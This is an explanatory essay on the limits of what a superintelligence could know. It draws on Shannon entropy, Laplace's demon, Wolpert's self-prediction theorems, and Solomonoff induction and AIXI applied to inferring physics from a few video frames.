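# Whether a superintelligence could fully know the world

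## What it would mean to know the world fully

A superintelligence is a hypothetical system that far exceeds humans, including large groups of experts, across almost all cognitive tasks. The British mathematician I. J. Good described such a system in the 1960s and called it an "ultraintelligent machine". Most writing since then has dealt with when one might arrive and what it might do to humanity. A separate question is whether any system, however capable, could know the world completely. If not, what would stop it, and would more intelligence, data or computing remove the obstacle?

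In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) describe roughly how capable a superintelligence would be. It would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and it would need perhaps a tenth of the time. This standard is very high, but it only compares the system with people, and a system could meet it while still getting a great many things wrong.

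*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) describes an implicit assumption that a superintelligence's power would be "practically unbounded", and gives three reasons people have for it. The first is that it would be an odd coincidence if humans were near the maximum of possible intelligence. The second is that machines already outperform people at some tasks. The third is the old view that the world is entirely predictable, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace expressed in 1814 by imagining an intellect that could calculate the whole future from the present. Only the third would support the word "unbounded". The first two show that intelligence can exceed the human level, which is compatible with a limit almost anywhere above it.

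*ASI as the New God* (2024), which compares artificial superintelligence (ASI) with the gods of several religions, treats the machine's "technological omnipotence" as unlimited by definition. People who fear superintelligence do not need so strong a claim. Yudkowsky, in *Superintelligent*, a wiki entry last edited in 2016, grants that such a system would not know everything and might be unable to give the exact number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun. He compares it to a supernova, which is not infinitely hot but is still far too hot for a flame-retardant suit to protect anyone. He claims only an advantage over humans, who could not tell whether the machine's estimate was too high or too low because it would already have considered anything they could think of. Genewein and colleagues likewise write that a superintelligence would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent". Heylighen (2026), in *The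 Evolutionary Origin of Values*, is more sceptical. He expects extra reasoning about societies, markets and ecosystems to bring diminishing returns, because the supply of reliable information to reason from is limited. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how high the limits are for different tasks.

Heninger and Johnson use "superintelligence" to mean a system with arbitrarily great cognitive ability, memory and computing power, limited only by the laws of physics. This definition is useful because any obstacle that stops such a system also stops every weaker one, whereas more capable systems might overcome the obstacles that stop present-day ones.

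### Four things full knowledge could mean

Knowing the world fully might mean knowing every fact, such as the position of every object, the number of atoms in the Sun, and what a particular farmer ate on a particular morning in 1340. It might instead mean predicting every event, understanding every general law that events follow, or knowing what to do.

Knowing every fact, knowing every law, and being able to predict everything are different, though people understandably confuse them. In a deterministic world, all the facts at one instant and all the laws would yield every prediction, given unlimited computing. If any of these is missing, some predictions may be out of reach. The rules of chess fit on a page, and every player knows them, yet nobody has worked out whether White can force a win. *The Structure of Opacity* (2025), an essay on the questions a superintelligence could not answer,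 makes the same point about physics. A machine that wrote down the true laws of nature would still lack most of their consequences, because the only way to learn the outcome of some processes is to run or simulate them step by step. Facts can also be lost permanently. If no trace of a farmer's breakfast survives, no amount of inference will reveal what it was.

Knowing what to do is harder still. A couple thinking of emigrating might still disagree about whether life would be better abroad or at home, even with a perfect forecast of both. *The Structure of Opacity* attributes this to plural values, and argues that a machine could lay out the tradeoffs but could not derive a single answer unless somebody supplied a procedure for settling them.

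The cases that follow test different senses of knowing the world fully, and an obstacle to one may not be an obstacle to another. Weather, births and elections test prediction. A neural network that forecasts planetary orbits tests knowledge of laws. An encrypted message tests knowledge of facts, since few people can read it even when they have it. Tests of wisdom concern knowing what to do.

### Readings, a fever, a diagnosis, a decision

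A nurse takes a patient's temperature at eight, noon and four o'clock and writes down 37.9, 38.6 and 39.2 °C. These numbers are data, meaning recorded observations that no one has yet interpreted.

Information is what a receiver can learn from data about a question, measured by how much the data reduce the receiver's uncertainty. The three readings on the patient's chart are highly informative to someone who asks whether she has a fever, but useless to someone who asks for her blood group.

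Knowledge is true, well-supported belief that a person can use beyond the cases it came from. A doctor who correctly concludes from a fever, an X-ray and a culture that a patient has bacterial pneumonia has knowledge in this sense, because the doctor can then say which drugs are likely to work and what will probably happen without them. This definition is stricter than everyday speech, in which a person also "knows" that the patient's temperature at noon was 38.6 °C. The stricter definition is useful because it lets us say that an archive could contain every fact but very little knowledge.

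Whether to treat is another question again. The patient may be ninety-four and may have asked for no more hospital care, or the culture may come back tomorrow and be worth waiting for. Wisdom is good judgement about what matters, what to do, and how far one's own knowledge reaches. (Textbooks often stack data, information, knowledge and wisdom into a pyramid, a theory with serious critics; the four words are useful without it.)

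Signal is the part of the data that bears on a given question, and noise is the rest. For the doctor, the climb from 37.9 to 39.2 is signal, and a wobble of a tenth of a degree between two readings a minute apart is noise. For a technician who wants to know whether the thermometer is faulty, the wobble is signal and the patient's fever is noise to subtract. Heylighen makes the related point that living things' values work as relevance filters, picking out the aspects of an overwhelming world that deserve attention. So no system could extract "the signal" from all the world's data, because no part of the data is signal until someone asks a question.

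### Entropy and mutual information

The American mathematician Claude Shannon gave uncertainty a unit in 1948. The entropy of an uncertain quantity X is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes and p(x) is the probability of each. A fair coin has two outcomes with probability ½, which gives exactly 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits: a bet on heads is usually right, so the flip has less left to reveal. A two-headed coin has an entropy of zero.

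Mutual information measures how much one thing tells about another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

where H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, for someone who has learned Y. Suppose a friend flips a fair coin in the next room and calls out the result, but misreads it at random one time in ten. A listener who hears "heads" should believe it with probability 0.9. The uncertainty left over is 0.47 bits, so the call carried about 0.53 bits about the coin. If the friend were wrong half the time, the calls would carry nothing. They would still be data, and there could be a million of them.

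A theorem called the data-processing inequality implies that nothing a listener computes from the call alone can carry more information about the coin than the call itself did. A superintelligence on the near side of the door will therefore be right nine times in ten, exactly as often as a child who repeats what the friend said. Ninety per cent is the predictive ceiling here, meaning the best accuracy any predictor could reach on a task, given stated information. The ceiling depends on that information. If the friend takes three independent looks and reports the majority, it rises to 97.2 per cent. If the friend tends to hesitate before a misreading, a sharp listener could also do better than ninety per cent, but only because the hesitation is further data that the first description left out. Many disputes about what a superintelligence could work out are disputes about what else was in the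 data.

The prediction horizon is how far ahead a forecast remains more accurate than a guess based on long-run averages.

Shannon's measures don't account for the computation needed to work something out. In *It's all in your head*, a paper on probability in physics, Fowlie (2026) imagines a program that prints either 1 or 0. It may compute the 10,000th binary digit of pi or draw on a source of randomness. The digit of pi is fixed, and an ideal reasoner who knew the program would have no uncertainty about it. An observer with limited time and computing power may only be able to guess.

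The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A very short program can output a million alternating ones and zeros, but a record of a million fair coin flips almost certainly has no program much shorter than the record itself. No general method exists for finding the shortest program for a given string.

### The die under the cup

Before someone throws a die, each face has a probability of one in six. Once the die has landed under a cup, the top face is settled, but a person who has not looked will still give each face a probability of one in six. This remaining uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that more data, better measurement or better models could remove it. Here, lifting the cup is enough. The uncertainty before the throw is usually considered aleatoric, meaning that it comes from chance and remains even when everything knowable in advance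 is known. The word comes from *alea*, Latin for a game of dice. Fowlie quotes the statistician Anthony O'Hagan, who describes such things as "unpredictable no matter how much information I might get".

Both kinds of uncertainty are often present at once. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) gives the example of an unfamiliar coin flipped only a few times. More flips will reveal whether the coin is biased, but the outcome of the next flip will still be a matter of chance.

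*Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) questions whether a coin toss is really random, since an observer with full knowledge of the coin's physical state could predict it better than chance. In machine learning, *JUCAL* (2026) notes, supposedly irreducible uncertainty can shrink when researchers measure additional features. Fauriat (2026), in *The frame problem in quantitative practice*, concludes that the boundary between reducible and irreducible uncertainty is a modelling decision about where to stop refining, not a property of the world. This seems right as a description of how engineers use the words, but it doesn't settle whether anything would stay uncertain for every possible observer. Radioactive decay seems to be an example of such uncertainty, because nothing anyone could measure beforehand would determine when an atom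 will decay, whichever model they chose. A claim that an uncertainty is irreducible is therefore clear only if it specifies which measurements could not reduce it.

Fauriat adds uncertainty about whether the analyst has chosen the right variables and categories, which neither word covers. He uses the old example of a turkey that is fed every morning and grows more confident with each feeding, so its confidence peaks just before it is killed for the holiday. A model's error bars do not reflect anything the model leaves out. He thinks any reasoning system has this problem, because each works from a finite description of the world.

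One possible reply is AIXI, an idealized mathematical agent that Genewein and colleagues use as the upper limit of machine intelligence. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, giving more weight to simple ones, so it would consider the farmer's plans from the start. But AIXI is uncomputable. Any system that someone could build is a bounded observer and has to leave some hypotheses out. It can widen its frame by exploring or by listening to other witnesses, as Fauriat allows, but it cannot certify from the inside that the frame is now wide enough.

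### The limits listed in *From AGI to ASI*

Genewein and colleagues list the limits on a superintelligence in a table with six entries, the first of which is physics. No signal can travel faster than light. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of memory, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Bremermann's limit caps the speed of computation at roughly 10⁵⁰ bits per second for each kilogram of matter, and the Bekenstein bound caps the information that a finite region with finite energy can contain. These limits are so far beyond what existing computers reach that they hardly matter for most purposes, but they do matter for a system meant to hold every fact, because any memory occupies a finite region.

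Some experiments on living organisms, economies or societies must run in real time because no simulation can replace them with enough precision. A superintelligence might have to wait twenty years to find out what a drug does to people over that period. It would also be limited in what it could build, because some logically possible arrangements of matter are physically impossible and building things takes time and energy. This mainly restricts its power, but it also limits its knowledge when finding something out requires an instrument that does not exist yet.

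The table puts incomplete knowledge and the finite precision of every measurement under ignorance, observability and controllability. The example of the friend calling out coin flips belongs here. Even the ideal predictor inside AIXI, which makes the fewest mistakes on average across all computable worlds, makes some while it learns.

The last two entries come from mathematics. Complexity theory is the study of how the computing resources needed to solve a problem grow with its size. For many problems, every known exact method becomes impractically slow in the worst case. Whether fast methods exist for a large class of these problems is the open question of P versus NP. The other entry is logic, which includes Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the halting problem. Gödel's theorem states that any consistent set of axioms that is rich enough for arithmetic and can be listed by a program leaves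 some true statements unprovable. The halting problem is to decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop, and no program can do this.

These six entries differ greatly in force. The halting problem applies to every computer anyone will ever build, while a better instrument can reduce a good deal of ignorance. None of the entries is about knowing what to do.

The table comes with a caveat that probably matters more than any of its rows. According to Genewein and colleagues, it is hard to tell from the limits whether a superintelligence could "cure" ageing, simulate a whole human brain or restore the pre-industrial climate. In chess, for example, the impossibility of perfect play turned out to be a poor guide to how well machines could play. Heylighen estimates that with about 30 possible moves a turn and 60 turns there are some 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences, more than there are particles in the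 universe. No machine will ever search them all, and Genewein and colleagues accept that a superintelligence will not play provably perfect chess. Yet chess programs have long been stronger than any human. *The Structure of Opacity* cites a Google DeepMind model that learned from the judgements of a leading chess engine and plays fast games at grandmaster level with no search at all, though it remains weaker than the engine it learned from.

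To rule out a practical capability, a theorem would have to show both that a problem is hard and that it has no good approximate solution. Genewein and colleagues think theory is much less useful for showing the second. They suspect that for many problems of interest, the only way to learn how good an approximation can be is to find one and run it.

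## Laplace's demon and the limits of a predictor inside the world

In his 1814 *Essay on probabilities*, Laplace imagined an intellect that knows, at a single instant, all the forces in nature and where everything is, and can analyse these data without limit. For this intellect, which became known as Laplace's demon, "nothing would be uncertain", and the future would be as plain as the past.

Laplace's confidence came from astronomy. The French mathematician Alexis Clairaut had calculated how the pull of Jupiter and Saturn would alter the path of Halley's comet, and in 1759 the comet rounded the Sun roughly when he had predicted. Laplace thought a molecule of air follows a path as certain as a planet's, and that the two seem different only because we don't know what moves the molecule. On this view, all uncertainty is epistemic. Laplace did not expect people to eliminate it, and wrote that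 the human mind would always remain "infinitely removed" from the intelligence he described.

The demon needs exact laws that leave nothing to chance, the exact present state of the world, and unlimited power to calculate. It must also be outside the world, a requirement Laplace did not mention, so that it can observe every particle without disturbing any, and so that nothing it thinks or writes down changes the future it is calculating. A superintelligence would be part of the world, since it would consist of matter, draw power, and give answers that other things respond to.

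The philosopher of physics Tim Maudlin thinks people have misread the passage. In *Actual Physics, Observation, and Quantum Theory* (2025), he says Laplace was writing about determinism, the view that the laws and the present state together allow only one future, and that the talk of what an intelligence could know was a literary device. Rudger Bošković had used the same device half a century earlier. This seems right, and it means a world could be deterministic and still unpredictable to everyone who lives in it.

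### Storing a litre of air

A litre of air at 0 °C and normal pressure contains about 2.7 × 10²² molecules. If the demon treats each one as a point and stores three numbers for its position and three for its momentum, at 32 bits per number, it needs 24 bytes per molecule and about 650 zettabytes for the litre. That would fill about 650 billion one-terabyte drives, or about eighty for every person alive.

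The record would still be approximate. In a cube ten centimetres across, 32 bits fix a coordinate to about a fortieth of a nanometre. This is much smaller than the width of a molecule, but Laplace's argument requires exact positions, and collisions between the molecules would quickly magnify the rounding errors.

Physics permits far better memories than these drives. The Bekenstein bound, which limits how much information a region can hold, grows with the region's radius and the energy inside it. For a one-kilogram device with a radius of ten centimetres, the limit is about 2.6 × 10⁴² bits, enough to store the record of the litre of air about 10¹⁷ times over. By Landauer's principle, erasing one such record at room temperature takes at least about 15 kilojoules, roughly the energy needed to warm a litre of water by four degrees. A simulation that overwrote the record at every step would use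 this energy each time, although computing that erases nothing can in principle avoid this. Neither limit would stop a superintelligence from storing a record of a litre of air, or of many litres.

A description of the whole world, however, must include the memory that stores it. Maudlin mentions "logical objections" to the idea that a part of the universe could contain a complete description of the whole. One such objection might come from counting states. Suppose the memory can be in m different states and everything else can be in r. The whole world then has m × r possible states, and a memory with only m states cannot have a separate one for each of them. Adding more memory does not help, because the added memory must also be described.

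This count shows that no memory inside the world could tell every possible world apart, but the actual world might have a short description. If the universe began in a very simple state and has always followed exact deterministic laws, a short program could generate all of it, so its Kolmogorov complexity would be low. The demon could then store that program instead of a record of every particle, though it would still have to run the program and find its own place in the output. If some events are truly random, there is probably no such short program, just as there is probably none for a long record of coin flips.

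### Measuring the world from inside

A demon with enough memory would still lack some of the data it needs. Because no signal travels faster than light, an observer can know only about events in its past light cone, the region from which light has had time to arrive. *On Causality and Predictivity* (2026) argues that this limit rules out predicting the future with certainty, even in a deterministic universe. What happens here in two days depends on everything that could reach us by then, including things already on their way that we cannot yet see. In Maudlin's example, an electromagnetic pulse that will destroy all life in two days is already heading for the Earth, and nobody could know about it in time to predict it. A longer record of past observations would not help, and neither would watch stations in deep space, since their warning would travel no faster than the pulse. For most purposes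 this hardly matters, because a superintelligence could give such a pulse a tiny probability and make its forecast anyway, though not with certainty.

Nearby things raise a different difficulty, because measuring something means interacting with it. *The View from Within* (Gonda, Fankhauser and De les Coves, 2026) studies this in a toy world of classical particles that have exact positions and momenta and follow deterministic laws. The observers are also made of particles, so whatever they learn must be stored in their own physical state.

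An observer's record and its ready state both matter. The record is the part of the observer's physical state that stores what it has learned, like the position of a needle on a dial. It might be the observer's entire state or only half of it, such as the positions of its particles without their momenta. The ready state is what the observer knows about its measuring instrument before the measurement begins. If the needle certainly starts at zero but its momentum is unknown, the ready state is half-known.

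Suppose an interaction moves a measuring device's needle by an amount equal to a particle's position. If the needle started at zero, it now shows where the particle is. Classical mechanics also requires a recoil, which here changes the particle's momentum by an amount equal to the needle's momentum. If the observer didn't know the needle's momentum at the start, then learning the particle's position has changed the particle's momentum by an amount the observer can't predict.

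Gonda and colleagues worked out how much an observer can learn in each case. They separated learning the object's state before the measurement from learning its state afterwards. They also considered repeatable measurements, which give the same result when done twice in a row, so what the observer learns about the earlier state is still true after the measurement.

| Instrument's ready state | Observer's record | State before | State after | Repeatable measurement |
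|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | Half its state | Half | Nothing | Nothing |
| Unknown | Its whole state | Everything | Nothing | Nothing |
| Half known | Half its state | Half | Half | Half |
| Half known | Its whole state | Everything | Everything | Half |
| Fully known | Either | Everything | Everything | Everything |

"Half" means at most half of the object's variables, for instance all the positions and none of the momenta. The fourth row is the most surprising: even an observer whose record is its entire physical state can learn only half of an object's variables by repeatable measurement if its instruments start out half known. This resembles Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, under which a quantum particle's position and momentum cannot both be known exactly, but the toy world contains no quantum theory or chance.

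The same observer can learn everything about the object's past by swapping the instrument's state with the object's. The observer then has a perfect copy of the object's earlier state, while the object has taken on the instrument's. Predicting the object's future is harder in this world than learning its past, and it is impossible if the instrument's initial state is completely unknown. Gonda and colleagues point out that this impossibility holds in any theory with reversible dynamics. If the object and the instrument could have started in any combination of states, they could also end in any combination, so the record gives no information about the object's final state.

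More intelligence would not help an observer in the fourth row, but knowing more about its instrument's ready state would. No process in the toy world can turn a half-known ready state into a fully known one. Gonda and colleagues leave open why a real observer's instruments should begin half known, but suggest that thermodynamics might supply a reason. The half limit therefore depends on instruments beginning half known, and has not been shown to be a law for all observers. An observer's size also limits what it can know. With a record in half of its variables, it can capture an object's full state only if it has at least twice as many variables as the object, so it cannot capture the full state of the world that contains it.

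### Wolpert's inference devices

Wolpert (2007) proved in *Physical limits of inference* that the demon could not be right about everything if it were part of the world, even with exact laws, complete data, and unlimited memory and speed. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert, 2017) sets out the theory more simply.

It begins with a set U of possible histories of the universe. Each history u covers all of space and time and obeys the laws of physics, whatever they are. Any fact about the world is then a function of u, and this includes facts about the predictor. Wolpert uses three such functions:

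- X(u) is how the predictor is set up, including the question it is considering.
- Y(u) is its answer, +1 for yes and −1 for no.
- Γ(u) is the quantity it is trying to infer, such as whether the sky over Greenwich is clear or cloudy at noon.

The pair (X, Y) is an inference device. It infers Γ if, for every value γ that Γ can take, there is a setup x such that in every history with X(u) = x,

Y(u) = +1 exactly when Γ(u) = γ.

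In other words, for each question of the form "will Γ be γ?", some way of setting up the device guarantees a correct answer. Wolpert gives a minimal example with three histories, which fits the weather like this:

| History | Question (X) | Answer (Y) | Sky at noon (Γ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | Will it be clear? | Yes | Clear |
| b | Will it be cloudy? | No | Clear |
| c | Will it be clear? | No | Cloudy |

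The device counts as inferring the state of the sky because every answer it gives is correct, even though nobody ever asks it "will it be cloudy?" on a day that turns out cloudy. The definition does not require the device to understand the question, work in any particular way, or even answer before the event.

This test is lenient, which makes the impossibility theorems stronger, since a device that fails it would fail any stricter one. The leniency also makes the positive results weaker. Wolpert shows that for any single quantity, some device can infer it, but his 2007 proof uses a device that only has to output "no", because each setup places it in a history where "no" is the right answer.

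### "Will your answer be no?"

The first demon theorem states that every device has some quantity it cannot infer. The proof takes that quantity to be the device's own answer, so that Γ = Y. To infer it, the device needs a setup that guarantees a correct answer to the question "will your answer be no?" No such setup exists, because Y(u) would have to be +1 (yes) exactly when Y(u) is −1 (no). Answering yes is wrong because the answer was not no, and answering no is wrong because the answer was no.

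The problem also arises when the question doesn't mention the demon, so it isn't just a word game. Suppose an electrician wires a lamp to the demon's output so that the lamp will be lit at noon if the demon answers no at eleven, and dark if it answers yes. At ten, someone asks the demon whether the lamp will be lit at noon. Either answer will be wrong. Choosing at random would not help, because the lamp responds to whichever answer the demon gives.

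Wolpert's argument does not need the electrician. He takes every state the universe could be in at eleven with the demon answering yes, and considers the set of states these would become by noon under the laws of physics. The demon must say at eleven whether the universe at noon will be outside this set. In Laplace's mechanics two different states never become the same state, so the universe will be outside the set exactly when the demon has answered no. Either answer is therefore wrong, even though the question is about the physical state of the world at noon, which the demon was supposed to know.

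The proof assumes only that the answer is a fact about the world. Chaos and quantum randomness may also make a predictor fail, but the theorem holds even in a finite, deterministic universe without chaos. It also holds if signals can travel faster than light and the demon has a computer that solves the halting problem. Giving the demon more time to think, or a program that already contains the correct answer, makes no difference. Because the definition doesn't depend on the order of events, the theorem covers observation and memory as well as prediction.

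A bystander who sees the demon's answer at eleven can easily say what the lamp will do, so a second demon might be able to answer the question the first cannot. Laplace could try to assemble a team of demons, with an overseer to pass each question to one that can answer it. But the team and its overseer together are another device with its own output, and the electrician can wire a lamp to do the opposite of whatever the team predicts.

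Self-prediction is still often easy. A woman who tells her family that she will be home by six may well be right, partly because she said it. A satnav predicts an arrival time by assuming the driver will follow its directions. The physicist Donald MacKay claimed that a prediction about someone's future cannot account for the effect of that person learning it. Wolpert rejects this in his papers because engineers build control systems that allow for such effects, but Marshall (2018), in *New proof reveals fundamental limits of scientific knowledge*, quotes Wolpert describing his own theory as "many different extensions" of MacKay's statement. The two remarks are compatible if MacKay's claim is narrowed to cases where a prediction's effect is always to make it wrong, so that no predictor can be right. In other cases, a prediction can often allow for its own effect.

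### Two predictors that predict each other

The second demon theorem states that no two distinguishable devices can each infer the other's answer. Two devices, which Wolpert calls Bob and Alice, are distinguishable if every setup of one can occur together with every setup of the other, so the question Bob considers doesn't restrict which question Alice considers.

Suppose Alice and Bob could each infer the other's answer. Let Y₁ be Bob's answer and Y₂ be Alice's, with +1 for yes and −1 for no. Bob would then have a setup for the question "will Alice say yes?" that guarantees Y₁ = Y₂, and Alice would have a setup for "will Bob say no?" that guarantees Y₂ = −Y₁. Because Alice and Bob are distinguishable, some possible history contains both setups. In that history Y₁ = Y₂ = −Y₁, which is impossible because Y₁ is either +1 or −1.

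The children's game of matching pennies has the same structure. Two players each show a coin. One wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ, so they cannot both always win. Therefore, at most one device in any group of mutually distinguishable devices can infer all the others. Wolpert also defines a stricter relation, strong inference, in which one device can reproduce another's answers for every way of setting the other up. No two devices can strongly infer each other, even if they are not distinguishable. Marshall reports that Wolpert jokingly calls one consequence the "monotheism theorem", because a universe could contain at most one device with the greatest possible knowledge. The same scientist at two different times counts as two devices, so a scientist could have that knowledge at one time at most.

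These results concern guaranteed correctness, and it is natural to ask what happens if both devices settle for being right most of the time. Wolpert measures accuracy on a scale where 1 means always right and 0 means no better than chance, using the best setup for each question. If each device has two setups, and these are equally likely and statistically independent, the product of the two accuracies is at most ¼. (The introduction to his later paper describes this as a result about probabilities of error, but the proposition itself bounds accuracies.)

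The reason is the clash in the proof above. Whenever one device has to answer "will the other say yes?" while the other has to answer "will the other say no?", exactly one of them will be wrong. With independent and equally likely setups this happens half the time, so the two error rates must add up to at least 50 per cent. If Bob and Alice share the errors equally, each can be right 75 per cent of the time, which is an accuracy of ½. If Bob predicts Alice perfectly, Alice can do no better than a coin toss when she predicts Bob.

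Independence is essential here. Wolpert gives an example of two distinguishable devices that can both get arbitrarily close to perfect accuracy, because the histories in which their questions clash are possible but very improbable. He calls the second theorem "barely true" in this case. Two superintelligences that rarely faced clashing questions could predict each other almost perfectly.

### How much the theorems rule out

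The theorems rule out a perfect predictor inside the world, and they are as secure as any result in logic, but they guarantee very few failures. The first theorem shows that each device has at least one question it cannot answer. If a second, distinguishable device can infer the first and the two do not simply give equivalent answers, Wolpert can raise that minimum to three. A predictor could fail on only these questions and be right about everything else anyone asked it. Wolpert writes that the limitations are often "not relevant", because people usually want to know about particular quantities and do not need a device that can infer all of them.

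The unanswerable questions are also rather contrived. The demon gets the lamp wrong only because someone wired the lamp to the demon's answer. Asteroids and bridges don't depend on the answer in this way, and an asteroid will follow the same path whatever the demon says, unless somebody acts on the warning. Even with the lamp, the demon could write a correct prediction in a private notebook while giving the wrong answer aloud. Someone could then wire a second lamp to the notebook, but only if they knew the notebook existed.

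Such wiring arises naturally when the thing being predicted is an opponent. If a goalkeeper announces which way he will dive, the striker will shoot the other way. Published forecasts that change what people do are a milder case, and the change does not always make the forecast wrong. A person could easily defeat a superintelligence's prediction about her next move if the machine had to tell her the prediction first and she was free to do the opposite. If the machine kept its prediction to itself, however, neither theorem would rule out a correct prediction. The second theorem rules out two independent predictors each inferring the other, but it allows a superintelligence to predict every human being perfectly while none of them can predict it.

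## What could be learned from three frames of a falling apple

Laplace gave his demon the laws of nature at the start. A real system would have to infer them from observations, and Yudkowsky claimed in his 2008 short story *That Alien Message* that a superintelligence would need very few. The story is set in a world where Einsteins are common. Stars begin to brighten or dim, one each second, so that every change carries one bit. Over a month and a half, Earth's telescopes record 4,194,304 bits, which turn out to form a grid of 256 rows and 512 columns. A second grid arrives ten years later and a third ten years after that. By then physicists have worked out that the grids are pictures of objects in a five-dimensional space, and they have a fairly good theory of how the objects move. The senders, who live and think far more slowly, never suspect how much the humans have learned, and the humans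 outwit them. The humans represent the artificial intelligence, and the senders represent us.

Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near using his data efficiently. He writes that a "Bayesian superintelligence" watching a webcam would invent general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple. General relativity is Einstein's theory of gravity as the curvature of space and time, and a Bayesian reasoner gives every hypothesis a probability and revises it as data come in. Yudkowsky adds that the theory would be "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis", since Newtonian mechanics might be ahead of it, but the system would be directly considering it. He says the system might even guess the theory from a single frame showing a bent blade of grass.

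### Solomonoff induction

Yudkowsky's standard for efficient use of data is Solomonoff induction, a method that the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964 for predicting the next symbol of any sequence, such as the bits from a webcam. It treats every computer program as a hypothesis about where the sequence comes from, and gives a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^−ℓ, which is the chance of producing that program by tossing a coin for each bit. The probability of a sequence x is the total weight of the programs that would print it:

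M(x) = Σ 2^−ℓ(p), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x.

Each new observation eliminates the programs that predicted something else, and the predictions of the remaining programs for the next symbol count in proportion to the programs' weights. A program starts with about a thousandth of the weight of one ten bits shorter, so simple explanations have the most weight until the data rule them out.

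In 1978 Solomonoff proved a strong guarantee. Suppose that the true source of a sequence of bits gives the next bit a probability μₜ of being 1, by some rule that a computer could follow, and that Solomonoff induction gives it a probability Mₜ. Then the squared errors, added up over the whole infinite sequence, have an expected total of

Σ E[(Mₜ − μₜ)²] ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K(μ),

where K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the source. If the shortest program that computes the source's probabilities is 1,000 bits long, the total is at most about 347. Any prediction that is off by more than 0.1 adds at least 0.01 to it, so on average there can be no more than about 35,000 such predictions in a sequence that never ends. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* calls this the key result in favour of using the method on long sequences of low complexity. The only assumption about the source, as *A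 Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) points out, is that it is computable. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* goes as far as to treat the problem of an unknown environment as solved for every task of this kind.

For the apple, the guarantee is weaker than it looks. It limits the total error but not when the errors occur. It also concerns predicting the next bit, which a system can do perfectly without determining which of several laws is true.

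No computer can carry out the method, either. It would have to know what every program will eventually print, including programs that run forever without printing anything, which would require solving the halting problem. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) reports that Solomonoff proved in 2003 that any predictor with the same guarantee must be uncomputable. The reason resembles the electrician's lamp. If a predictor is computable, another program can run it and then output whichever bit it assigns the lower probability. The predictor is then off by at least ½ at every step, so its total error is infinite.

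*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) describes algorithms that get closer to M(x) with every step. But being close on average may not help in the world a system actually inhabits. According to *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026), a predictor can match the ideal almost perfectly overall, while its total error in a particular world grows exponentially with that world's complexity. In the proof, the errors occur in histories to which the ideal predictor assigns very low probability, so they barely affect the average, but the particular world is one where those histories are certain to happen.

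AIXI, the idealized agent that served earlier as the upper limit of machine intelligence, adds decisions to this predictor. At each step, it uses Solomonoff's weighted mixture of hypotheses to forecast the results of every possible plan, takes the first action of the plan with the highest expected total reward, and receives an observation and a reward. As Genewein and colleagues explain, AIXI therefore explores without a separate instruction to do so, because giving up some reward now can be worthwhile if an experiment might reveal how to get more later. It stops exploring when it no longer expects further experiments to gain enough to justify them. No agent does better on average over all computable worlds when simple worlds count for more, though other agents can do better in particular worlds. AIXI would also hold general relativity as a hypothesis before the first frame arrived, assuming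 the theory is computable. Yudkowsky's claim is therefore trivially true of AIXI, and the interesting question is how the frames change the theory's probability.

### Start, speed and acceleration

Suppose an apple drops from rest in front of a camera that takes 30 frames a second. In the first three frames it has fallen 0, 0.545 and 2.18 centimetres. If the acceleration is constant and the frames are a time τ apart, then

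a = (y₂ − 2y₁ + y₀) / τ².

Here the numerator is 1.09 centimetres, and dividing it by (1/30 s)² gives 9.81 metres per second squared. *Physics from Video* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula to extract accelerations from film. Two frames give only a speed, which is why the third matters in Yudkowsky's story and in his claim about the apple.

The formula has three unknowns (the starting point, speed and acceleration), and three frames give three equations, so it can fit any three positions exactly, even those of a balloon in a gust of wind. The perfect fit is therefore no evidence that the acceleration is constant. Testing that requires at least a fourth frame.

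In Solomonoff's terms, a law gains weight by shortening the description of the data. Stating a position to the nearest millimetre within a metre takes about ten bits. Over three frames the law saves nothing, because its three constants take about as many bits to state as the three positions. It saves about ten bits for each later frame. An apple that falls one metre appears in 14 frames, so the law would save about 110 bits over the entire fall. Any other rule that implied constant acceleration would save the same amount.

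If measurement error could put each position off by half a millimetre, the acceleration could be anything from 8.0 to 11.6 metres per second squared. General relativity's corrections to Newtonian gravity near the Earth's surface are of order GM/Rc², or about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, where G is the gravitational constant, M and R are the Earth's mass and radius, and c is the speed of light. Over a fall of 2.18 centimetres, they amount to 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ metres, roughly a seventh of the width of a hydrogen atom. Even a camera that could resolve this difference could not show which theory was right, because three frames yield a single acceleration and Newton's theory could match it with a very slightly heavier Earth.

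### When two theories predict the same pixels

Bayes' rule gives the effect of the frames on the odds between the two theories:

odds afterwards = odds before × P(frames | Einstein) / P(frames | Newton).

If both theories give the frames the same probability, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. Suppose the shortest program for Newton's theory is 100 bits shorter than the shortest one for Einstein's. (The real difference depends on the programming language, and might favour Einstein's.) Newton's theory then starts with odds of 2¹⁰⁰ to one, or about 10³⁰ to one, and would have the same odds after three million such frames. A superintelligence could think of more theories than a person and work out their predictions more accurately, but the frames still wouldn't change the odds between two theories that give them the same probability.

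The general result is the data-processing inequality, which also applied to the friend calling out coin flips. Let W be some fact about the world, D the data, and C anything that a system computes from D with no other access to W. Then

I(W;C) ≤ I(W;D).

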